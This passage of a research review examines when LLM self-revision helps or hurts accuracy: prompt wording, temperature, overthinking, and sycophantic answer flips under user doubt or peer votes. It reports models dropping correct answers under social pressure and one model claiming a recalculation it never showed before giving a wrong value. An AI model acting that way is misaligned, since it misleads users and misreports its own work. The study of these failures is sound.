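| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5% | 53.6 → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7% | 52.8 → 52.8% |
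| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3% | 53.6 → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, but no model did. These models are older, but two newer ones also did worse on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

People started out worse than every model on the film ratings and TISER, so they had more room to improve. MalAlgoQA is the fairest comparison because people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began almost level. On that test, people gained five points and Claude lost 1.4.

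The wording of the prompt may also have hurt the models' performance. It described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change film ratings only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less and the damage shrank, though some remained. Attributing the answer to someone else could equally have helped, because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models leave mistakes in their own output that they correct when someone else appears to have made them.

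### Does the model examine its old answer?

Tao and colleagues think that a model asked to reconsider mostly generates another answer instead of looking for errors in the one it has. They tested this by running the second pass ten times with the first answer in view and ten times without it. If the models usefully check their earlier work, they should do better when they can see it.

On MalAlgoQA, it made no statistically significant difference for four of the five models, and it lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.9 to 80.9 percent. On TISER, it again made no significant difference for four models but raised Claude's accuracy from 53.0 to 54.8 percent. (Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but their own table of tests marks this gain as significant.)

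The film ratings fit this explanation less well. Claude's error was 1.59 on its first attempt, 1.59 on a fresh attempt and 2.05 when it could see its first answer. All five models did significantly worse when they could see their earlier rating, so either the old answer or the request to agree or disagree with it made the ratings less accurate. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted towards a default rating, but they don't rule out other causes.

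On MalAlgoQA, the models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models can detect their errors, which would count against the explanation. But the imaginary model at the start of this section fixed its wrong answers 19 times as often as it spoiled its right ones, without reviewing any of them. Wrong answers cluster on questions where a model is uncertain, and a new attempt at those questions is likely to give a different answer. The ratio would show detection only if it exceeded the one that fresh attempts produce.

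In a further experiment, the models were told whether each of their MalAlgoQA answers was right, so they didn't have to detect their own errors. Each question has four options, so a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent of its errors and Claude 37 percent. GPT-4o corrected 33 percent, no better than guessing, and Mistral and Llama each corrected only about 17 percent. The feedback did protect right answers, with every model keeping at least 97 percent of them, and this was most of its benefit for the weaker models.

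Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, found a similar weakness in repair on a more open task. They asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test, without copying known ones. Only 59 of 256 first attempts were valid. The models then retried the failures, usually after writing a diagnosis. In 85 percent of the retries that failed again, the new question had the same kind of fault as the old one. Without a diagnosis, the figure was 89 percent, so the diagnosis made little difference. Retrying still raised the share of valid questions from 23 to 44 percent, but only failures were retried, so the share could not have fallen. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure how often revision makes a valid question worse.

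Tao and colleagues draw a more general conclusion, that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. Their measure for multiple-choice tasks comes down to

$$\Delta I = \log_2 \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the model gives the right answer before and after revision. As they acknowledge, this is accuracy in different units, so it can't prove the general claim. The SAT results are good evidence against it. A formula already contains everything needed to decide whether an assignment works, and a model that checks the clauses on a second pass learns nothing from outside. It simply does work that it skipped the first time. On tasks where no such work is available, the claim looks much more plausible.

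### The favourable evidence

CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, has some of the best results for revision. Tie and colleagues compared several correction methods. For two of them, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones on three question sets. In chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them, and revises. CoVe corrected 40.8 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 percent of right ones. RARR, which isn't intrinsic self-correction because it looks up outside evidence before revising, corrected 47.1 percent and spoiled 4.5 percent.

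Combining these rates with Claude's baseline on each set gives the following changes.

| Question set | Baseline | CoVe: recovery / harm | CoVe: implied change | RARR: recovery / harm | RARR: implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6 / 8.1% | +18.8 points | 30.7 / 5.5% | +19.0 points |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0 / 8.0% | +0.2 points | 49.3 / 4.3% | +5.7 points |
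| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1 / 6.7% | +0.2 points | 51.3 / 4.5% | +2.0 points |

On AQUA and HotpotQA, CoVe corrects almost exactly as many answers as it makes wrong, as an independent second attempt would. Almost all of its benefit comes from GPQA. RARR does better on the two easier datasets, where a model can use outside evidence to resolve questions it can't resolve by rereading its answer.

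The GPQA gain is large, and luck can't explain it, but the baseline was strangely low. It averaged 18.6 percent across all the models, and three models scored below 10 percent, while random guessing gets about 25 percent on GPQA in its usual four-option form. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models lost answers on the first prompt through formatting or haste, and almost any second prompt might have recovered some of them.

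On a sample of MATH competition problems, CoVe raised accuracy from 68.5 to 75.0 percent and used about two and a half times as many tokens as the plain prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step used nearly as many tokens but reached only 69.5 percent, so the verification questions, and not just the extra text, seem to have improved accuracy in this case.

Whether self-correction raises or lowers scores can also depend on the method, so testing only one method can be misleading. Averaged over models, Self-Refine improved scores on all six question sets on which Tie and colleagues tested it. *Reflexion* without its tools lowered scores by 10 to 19 points on five of the same six.

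Differences in the models' initial accuracy explain much of the remaining disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had so few right answers on HLE that it could lose most of them and still gain accuracy, while a far lower harm rate was enough to reduce Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on BoolQ. The studies also treat missing answers differently. Zhang counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so a revision that only fixes the format counts as a gain, while *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* excludes cases in which the model returned no response.

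### Are a strong model's errors harder to repair?

Li found that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, a result he calls the "accuracy-correction paradox." His explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) repeats this explanation but doesn't test it.

Later results are mixed. On the short-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini Pro was by far the most accurate of five models and repaired 9 percent of its errors, compared with 14 to 24 percent for the others, which fits Li's pattern. On the multiple-choice part, it was again the most accurate, but it repaired 25 percent of its errors, a larger share than three of the other four models did. On SAT, it repaired every error. The pattern therefore holds on some tasks but can't be assumed for a new one.

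Where weaker models do correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, repeated answering offers a simpler explanation. If a strong model gets most questions right every time, its remaining errors are mainly on questions it gets wrong every time, and another attempt won't help. A weaker model has more questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The strong model's errors may well be deeper in Li's sense, but a weak model could correct more of its errors just by answering again, without being any better at finding them.

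Li's other results tend to support this. When he asked the models to locate their error and then gave them that location as a hint, their correction rates fell, from 26.8 to 15.5 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1 to 12.8 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. A wrong location may lead the model to keep the faulty part of its solution when starting again would work better. By contrast, Claude 3 Haiku reached 60.8 percent with repeated rounds of checking and solving again.

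*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) gave models the true location of the mistake, and accuracy improved overall. However, this help could lower accuracy when it was already high. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, by the paper's calculations, a baseline of 50 percent would rise to 68.6 percent, while a baseline of 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent.

### Right answers abandoned within one chain of thought

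Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often reconsider unprompted, so they can lose a correct answer before a separate review begins. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks, and then declines. It also notes that models sometimes discard a correct answer they have been given and continue reasoning.

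Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tried to measure how much accuracy models that reason about images and text lose by continuing past a right answer. They cut each chain of thought at every line break, forced the model to answer from what it had written so far, and looked for cases where it gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. This happened on 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of free-form questions. They found the effect in text-only models too. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model VL-Rethinker finished with 83.6 percent accuracy. It would have reached 90.7 percent if someone with the answer key had stopped it at its first right answer.

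These figures probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it had settled on. The experimenters forced out each early answer by adding a line, written in the model's voice, about suddenly finding the solution, so the model may never have settled on that answer. A chain of 20 steps also gives the model 21 chances to be right once, including a guess before any reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more of a problem in multiple choice, where the measured rate was lower. This is a fair point, but the two groups contain different questions, so they may differ in more than answer format.

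In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition mathematics problems with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early. They read 80 cases in which a right answer at one limit had become wrong at a higher one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the text degraded.

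The paper's totals are less trustworthy than its examples. Reported accuracy peaks at 55.8 percent and then falls to 54.9, a difference of about half a problem out of 60. A single run with no randomness should produce a whole number of correct answers, but neither figure corresponds to one. The reported number of harmful flips between a starting limit and 16,000 tokens also rises as the starting limit increases, although a shorter stretch of reasoning can't contain more flips than the longer stretch that includes it.

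*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that phrases announcing a change of approach were more than four times as common in wrong chains of thought as in right ones. This could be because models abandon good approaches, but hard problems would produce the same pattern, since they cause both false starts and wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues used the word "Wait" to prolong reasoning. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding the same word after a mistaken output led models to correct errors that they had otherwise left alone. But the test included only mistaken outputs, so it could not measure whether the prompt also leads models to change correct answers.

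## Experiments that change only the wording of the revision request

A model asked to review its own work gets a new instruction but no new facts about the task. That instruction can imply that the first answer is wrong, as "Find the mistake" does. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model's first answers fixed and change only the wording of the revision request.

### What different requests imply

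| Type of request | Example | What it implies about the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-presupposing | "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" | It has problems |
| Neutral | "Please verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer to the question" | It may be right or wrong |
| Keep by default | "Keep it unless you can identify a concrete arithmetic or constraint contradiction" | It stands unless the model finds a specific fault |

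Huang and colleagues used the request that presupposes an error in the experiments that cast doubt on unaided revision. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues proposed replacing it with the neutral request. They illustrated the difference with a question about where to find a snake in tall grass. The options included a field and a tropical forest, and the model correctly chose the field.

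When next prompted to find problems, the model wrote that snakes also live in forests and near water, but it still concluded that "field" was correct. It switched to "tropical forest" only after it was prompted to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. Under the neutral wording, the model made the same remark about other habitats, pointed out that the question specifies tall grass, and kept its answer. In this case, the model changed a correct answer because the last prompt treated an irrelevant remark as a problem to fix, not because of the review itself.

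### Five instructions, identical first answers

One transcript can't show how often this happens. Zhang ran a larger test on BoolQ, the yes/no reading questions, with 11 models and five instructions. Each model's first answers were the same under all five.

The "neutral" instruction asked for a consistency check and told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, so it already favored keeping the answer. "Stay" and "hard-stay" favored keeping it more strongly. "Switch" and "hard-switch" encouraged the model to change its answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

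Average accuracy fell under every instruction, but least under the neutral one. Stronger wording in favour of switching added more harmful flips than helpful ones. Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so small differences between instructions may be noise.

The extra harm could occur even if the models were better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, because Zhang counts flips as shares of all questions, and most first answers on BoolQ are right. Suppose a model starts at 85 percent, and a sterner instruction makes it reverse an extra 10 percent of its right answers and an extra 30 percent of its wrong ones. The instruction is three times as likely to flip a wrong answer as a right one, but it adds 8.5 harmful flips per 100 questions and only 4.5 helpful ones. BoolQ also makes repairs easy, because reversing a wrong yes/no answer always corrects it.

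On average, both "stay" instructions reduced accuracy more than the neutral one, which is odd because a model that always obeyed an instruction to keep its answer would lose no accuracy. Perhaps the mention of contradictions led the models to look for some, or perhaps some of the second outputs were unreadable, which Zhang scores as wrong. Either way, a request that more strongly favours keeping the answer isn't automatically safer.

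The test also suggests that instruction wording may explain some of the apparent difference between tasks in Zhang's comparison across 82 settings. Zhang adapted the default instruction to the task. Arithmetic runs could use an instruction to keep the answer by default, while the Corr2Cause instruction was to correct the answer if the premise did not justify it.

### Why the wording changes the answer

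The simplest explanation is that the model treats the request as evidence that its answer is wrong. Suppose it gives its answer a 90 percent chance of being right, and has learned that people are ten times as likely to ask it to find a mistake when there is one. After the request, the odds that the answer is right drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 10, or about 47 percent, so changing it looks reasonable. This inference would be sensible if the request came from a teacher who had read the answer. But an automatic loop sends the same request whether the answer is right or wrong, so the request carries no information about whether there is a mistake.

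The snake transcript and the effect of Zhang's "switch" wording fit this explanation, but the "stay" results don't, because accuracy fell even when the instructions suggested that the answer was right.

Training data may also explain the losses under "stay". If most of the revisions in a model's training data start from a faulty draft, the model may learn that a change normally follows a request to revise, whatever the request says. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced failures by training models further on a few examples. This is a different group from the Zhang of the five-instruction test. Their result shows that training can change the habit, but it doesn't show that training caused it.

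*Self-Correction Bench* attributes models' failure to fix their own mistakes to a different feature of the data, which is that human demonstrations rarely contain corrections. Both accounts could be true. A model that saw few corrections, nearly all of them starting from an error, might seldom correct itself unprompted but change its answer too readily when asked. Testing this would require counting how often the revisions in training data start from a correct draft.

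The model may also simply give the latest instruction more weight than the original question. In a paper that first appeared in December 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on simple factual questions and on three more complex tasks. On the factual questions, the models wavered in both their intermediate and final answers. They also showed what the paper calls "prompt bias", in which the revision prompt pulls the answer away from what the question calls for. On the complex tasks, the failures resembled human cognitive biases. One of the remedies Zhang and colleagues proposed was to repeat the question when asking for the revision, so that the model reads it again shortly before answering. They report that this helped.

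Later work suggests that repeating the question in the revision prompt is not enough to stop revision from lowering accuracy. The prompts in Zhang's 2026 study contained the original question, the previous answer and the instruction, and all five instructions still lowered average accuracy. Zhang also measured the probability that one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the correct answer before and after revision, and it fell on a substantial share of questions. But the study didn't test prompts without the question, so it can't show how much worse the results would have been without it.

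Reitich found related effects without changing the instruction. In one experiment, a model chose among four candidate answers, and reordering them changed both the harm rate and the recovery rate. In another, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from Mistral in the prompt. Nobody asked it to review anything or suggested that it had made a mistake, but it still lost 114 of its 419 right answers and corrected only 32 of its 81 wrong ones. Even when a request contains no hint of error, other text in the prompt can therefore draw the model away from a right answer.

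An instruction can also stop a model from correcting an error. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that routine task requests often suppressed factual corrections in eight models, at rates from 19 to 90 percent. Its analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that they registered the false content, but their attention shifted towards carrying out the request. This situation differs from self-review, but it makes the explanation more plausible because in both cases the instruction strongly affects whether the model acts on what it can detect.

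### The 2024 dispute over neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues argued that Huang and colleagues had found unaided revision harmful because they used prompts that presupposed an error and because of their choice of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Liu and colleagues claimed that models can correct themselves when the prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero, which makes the model pick the most likely word every time.

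Their argument for zero temperature treats the review as a choice between two verdicts. If the model gives the verdict "correct" a probability of $\alpha$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it gives that verdict with probability

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9 for a right answer, the model rejects that answer 10 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 1 percent at 0.5, and never at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces random rejections of answers the model usually accepts. Liu and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt revision by GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was more robust.

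But the most likely verdict can be wrong. If the model also has a 90 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer, it will always accept that answer at zero temperature. Zero temperature can also magnify the effect of biased wording. Suppose a change of wording lowers $\alpha$ for a right answer from 0.55 to 0.45. At a temperature of 1, the chance of rejection rises from 45 to 55 percent. At zero, it rises from 0 to 100 percent.

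The reported gains were small. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 at zero temperature on CommonsenseQA, the benchmark that contains the snake question. They varied whether the model reasoned before its first answer, and whether its review gave the verdict before or after the reasons.

| First answer | Review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.92% | 76.00% |
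| With reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.92% | 76.49% |
| Without reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.35% | 74.77% |
| Without reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.35% | 75.92% |

These percentages fit the benchmark's usual development set of 1,221 questions. If the experiment used that set, the first gain is one question and the other changes are seven questions each. In the last row, the model's accuracy after review is exactly what it was when it reasoned before its first answer. A better first prompt would have achieved the same accuracy without a second pass, which was one of Huang and colleagues' complaints about earlier successes. Whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first in the review may matter, though. Liu and colleagues expected the loss in the third row because a model that gives its verdict before any reasoning may go on to justify a bad verdict.

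Kamoi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, finding no fair demonstration that prompting alone worked on general tasks. Since then, studies have tested parts of the claim. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* used zero temperature throughout and found gains in most of its pairings of model and test. But on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 13.25 percent of all its answers from right to wrong. Its baseline was only 35 percent, so it lost about 38 percent of its right answers. Zero temperature clearly doesn't prevent harmful flips. (The study did not compare different wordings, so it can't show whether a more neutral prompt would have reduced the harm.)

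In Zhang's test, the neutral instruction did the least damage, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but it still lowered average accuracy. The test doesn't settle whether neutral wording combined with zero temperature works, because Zhang's models did not all run at the same temperature. By contrast, Tie and colleagues found that Self-Refine raised average accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 79.96 to 81.06 percent, the smallest of its gains on six question sets. Neutral wording may well reduce harm, and zero temperature may help some models, but the evidence doesn't support relying on the two together as a general method of self-correction.

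### Asking the model to verify first

Liu and Meng tested a prompt that makes the model verify its answer before revising it. The prompt eliminated GPT-4o-mini's harmful flips and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. They compared it with their ordinary prompt on the same tasks, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 times (McNemar's test). Models whose harm rates were already below 0.5 percent barely changed.

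This is good evidence that wording can cause and prevent harm, at least for GPT-4o-mini, but much weaker evidence that it can lead the model to repair wrong answers. If the new prompt really ruined no right answers, the whole 0.2-point gain came from repairing just two answers in every 1,000. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that a prompt can stop revision from doing damage, but that real gains require a higher recovery rate, which probably has to come from training.

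Verifying answers before revising them doesn't always prevent damage either. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged whether their answers were correct and then tried to correct the ones they judged wrong. They could not reliably identify their correct answers, and over several rounds they introduced more errors than they corrected.

Repeated rounds make a model more likely to reject a right answer. Even a model that approves 98 percent of right answers in each round will reject almost 10 percent of them at least once in five rounds, if its verdicts are independent. Verify-first prompting worked for GPT-4o-mini because the model stopped changing its right answers, but another model given the same prompt may keep changing them.

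### How a cautious prompt can suppress repairs

A loop that never changes an answer has a harm rate of zero. Zhang's run of OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K came very close to this, with no flips in either direction, because of the keep-by-default rule. The model explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, and the procedure kept another 432 by default. Only 533 of the model's answers were right, so at least 768 of these 1,301 were wrong. The loop preserved every right answer, but skipping the second pass would have done the same with less computation.

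Many of those errors may have been easy to fix, because the run's 256-token limit probably left some calculations unfinished. A model that started over might have solved some of these problems, but the usual arithmetic instruction in Zhang's study was to act as "a verifier, not a fresh solver".

Other models responded differently to this kind of request. In similar runs on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B chose to change 731 answers and gained 25.5 points. Olmo-3.1-32B, a larger relative of the model with no flips, chose to change only 26 answers, and its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 48.6 percent. Its few changes seem to have been good, but more than half of its answers were still wrong. An instruction that leads one model to change few answers can lead another to change most of them, so a prompt needs testing on the model that will use it.

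The best level of caution also depends on the baseline accuracy. Suppose a bold prompt has a recovery rate of 40 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, while a cautious one has a recovery rate of 15 percent and a harm rate of 1 percent.

| Baseline accuracy | Change with the bold prompt | Change with the cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| 50% | +17.5 points | +7.0 points |

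The cautious prompt does better at the higher baseline because there are more right answers to protect. At the lower baseline, it misses more than half of the available gain. A wording that only makes the model more willing to change its answers fixes more wrong answers but also breaks more right ones, and a wording that only makes it less willing does the reverse. To improve both results, a wording has to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

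Some prompts may do this by naming a particular thing to check. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that lists the key steps of a solution, checks each one, sometimes with Python, and begins correcting at the first error. One experiment ran several versions of the method from the same first answers to 170 problems. The version without an explicit prompt to check for omissions solved 72.4 percent, while a version that kept the prompt but could not update its plan between rounds solved 76.5 percent. The gap is only seven problems, and the two versions differ in more than the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. On a problem that asked for all integer solutions, the full method gave the correct set of 1, 2 and 3, but the version without the prompt also included 4 and 5.

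## Experiments with wrong feedback and unsupported doubt

In the experiments so far, the request to revise came from whoever wrote the prompt. An objection is different because it seems to come from someone who has read the answer and disagrees with it, such as a user or another agent. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because someone objects, not because of evidence. (Researchers also use the word for flattery and for echoing a user's opinions.)

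Suppose the model has correctly answered that the library fine is $2.90. Experimenters can object in three ways.

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" |
| A wrong answer asserted | "I think it's $5.00." |
| A wrong answer with an argument | "It's $5.00, because the higher rate applies once a book is a week late." |

When feedback only expresses doubt, the model has nothing to check except its own work. Feedback that asserts a different answer makes switching easy because the model has a replacement ready. Feedback that includes an argument gives the model steps to test, but those steps can also mislead it. A model that keeps its answer under one kind of feedback may change it under another, so a single "sycophancy rate" means little without the wording of the feedback used to measure it.

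### From FlipFlop to current models

In 2023, Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, which challenged models' answers by asking only "Are you sure?" According to a summary in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed 46 percent of their answers on average across seven classification tasks. This figure includes changes to answers that were initially wrong, so it isn't a harm rate. The overall sycophancy rate in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, has the same problem. *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that rate as about 58 percent, but most of those changes were from wrong to right.

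More recent work separately counts right answers that become wrong (harm) and wrong answers that become right (recovery). *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged a Qwen and a Llama model with simple doubt, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. The harm rates were 41.8 and 43.1 percent, and the recovery rates were 12.5 and 14.0 percent. By the break-even formula, pushback at these rates raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 25 percent. The most damaging wording differed between the two models. Simple doubt flipped more of Qwen's right answers than emotional appeals did, and the reverse was true for Llama.

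The imbalance seems to shrink as models grow. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found that the ratio of harm to recovery fell with size, reaching parity at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted that harm would dominate at every size. Even at parity, though, pushback lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above 50 percent.

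The same study warns about replies that drop the right answer without choosing another. Bare doubt did more damage than emotional appeals to its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model when only switches to a wrong answer counted. Emotional appeals looked worse when abandoned answers counted too, although this second difference could be chance.

Current commercial models vary widely in how often they reject correct work when a user insists it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. The student insisted that the work was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and demanded to know where the mistake was. On problems that the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work 1.6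 percent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50 percent. Skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict whether a model would confirm correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 percent of the problems but confirmed only 78 percent of the correct solutions.

Some of these rejections may not be sycophancy, because a disagreeing answer key is decent evidence of an error if the student is telling the truth. Apostolakis and colleagues also never asked a neutral question about the same correct work, so they can't say how much of it the models would have rejected anyway.

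### The same model can resist doubt and yield to an opinion

Huang and Zhang (2026) included the missing control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. (This Huang is not the one who led the 2023 work on self-correction.) They replayed each conversation with and without the objection, keeping everything else identical, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict with the objection. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven recent models.

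On 240 short moral scenarios, how often a model gave way to an opposing opinion had almost no correlation with how often it gave way to doubt (the rank correlation averaged −0.01). GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case.

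Uncertainty explains some of the effect of opinions on the models' answers. The effect was almost 40 points larger in scenarios where a model's repeated answers were split than in those where all 21 of its trial answers agreed. But the answers agreed in most scenarios, and those scenarios still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

Moral verdicts can't be checked against a correct answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models an arithmetic task that involved tracking two counters through many rounds. Two of the models changed their answers often, but in different ways. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote out the calculation again. It abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated an opposing opinion and by 65 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly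 switched without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. In one transcript, it had correctly followed 54 rounds, then announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value.

Written work can also make a model less likely to abandon its answer under pressure. When Huang and Zhang placed a full, correct derivation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the turn gave just a value and verdict. A derivation with one corrupted round also made the model slower to drop the resulting wrong answer. The benefit of correct derivations didn't clearly reappear on new problems, so it may depend on the particular cases.

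### When the wrong answer comes with an argument

A bad argument doesn't always add to the pressure. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) put a wrong suggestion, in one of three forms, directly after the text of counterintuitive probability problems. They compared each model's accuracy on the same problems with and without the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Average relative fall in accuracy |
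|---|---|
| A wrong number that human intuition often produces | 11% |
| The same number with an invented, fallacious justification | 7% |
| A wrong solution that another model had actually written | 34% |

A relative fall of 34 percent would take a model from 60 percent accuracy to about 40 percent. Every model was affected, and reasoning step by step before answering gave no clear protection. For each problem, Avena and colleagues chose the solution from the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong. Because a good model had already made these errors, other models may have found them harder to detect than the fallacies the researchers invented.

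The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the argument, because another model's solution can bring a different wrong number as well as different reasoning. There were also only 20 counterintuitive problems. The model saw the suggestion before answering, so the study measured misled first answers, not harmful flips. The result is still worrying for a revision loop that uses a model as critic, because a critic that is wrong supplies the same kind of plausible reasoning.

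*Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with arguments against correct answers they had already given. How often the models switched answers varied greatly, even when their accuracy was similar. The switching rate depended more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument. Attributing the argument to the challenged model itself reliably made it switch more often, which is a bad sign for loops where a model acts on its own critique.

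Reitich's experiment with worked solutions shows what happens when the helper is sometimes right. Llama 3.2's losses after reading Mistral's solutions came up earlier as an effect of extra text in the prompt. He also had Mistral read Llama 3.2's solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems.

| Model solving the problem | Solution it read | Accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
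|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8 → 67.4% | 114 of 419 (27%) | 32 of 81 (40%) |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 34.6 → 85.2% | 10 of 173 (6%) | 263 of 327 (80%) |

Mistral's help made Llama much less accurate than it would have been had it ignored that help, while Llama's help greatly improved Mistral's accuracy, to about what it would have achieved by copying Llama every time. The prompt didn't tell either model how reliable its helper was. The experiment used small models and generated arithmetic problems, and the helper offered a solution rather than a critique. Even so, the table gives a good reason to check a critic's accuracy on the task before letting it influence a stronger model's answers.

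### Outvoted by other agents

In systems with several agents, the objection may be only that the other agents chose a different answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared unanimous panels of peers with mixed ones. Unanimously wrong panels increased harmful flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, much more than unanimously right panels increased helpful flips. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably reduce the harmful flips while preserving the helpful ones.

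*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) showed models a tally of how a panel had voted, sometimes with the panel's average confidence, but no arguments. A unanimous wrong panel produced about 2.2 times as many harmful flips as a mixed panel. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after seeing that three peers had chosen it.

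Following a majority can still be reasonable. Suppose a question has two options, and three peers, each right 60 percent of the time, all disagree with the model. If their errors are independent, their votes multiply the odds in favour of their answer by $(0.6/0.4)^3$, or about 3.4. A model that gave its own answer a 70 percent probability should lower that to 41 percent and switch, while one that started at 90 percent should lower it to 73 percent and keep its answer. But if the peers are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, three votes provide little more evidence than one. The multiplier is then about 1.5, and even the first model should keep its answer.

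Hu built every panel to disagree with the model whether the model was right or wrong, so the votes carried no information about the answer. The model had no way to know this, and an agent in a real system has the same problem when its peers miss the same errors it does.

When the agents revised in response to one another, the starting majority usually prevailed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with 71 to 100 percent accuracy, and groups that started mostly wrong ended with 0 to 32 percent. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 agents didn't help. Hu argues that filtering out harmful revisions afterwards requires knowing whether the first answer was right, and suggests mixing the peers or bringing in outside evidence before the agents revise.

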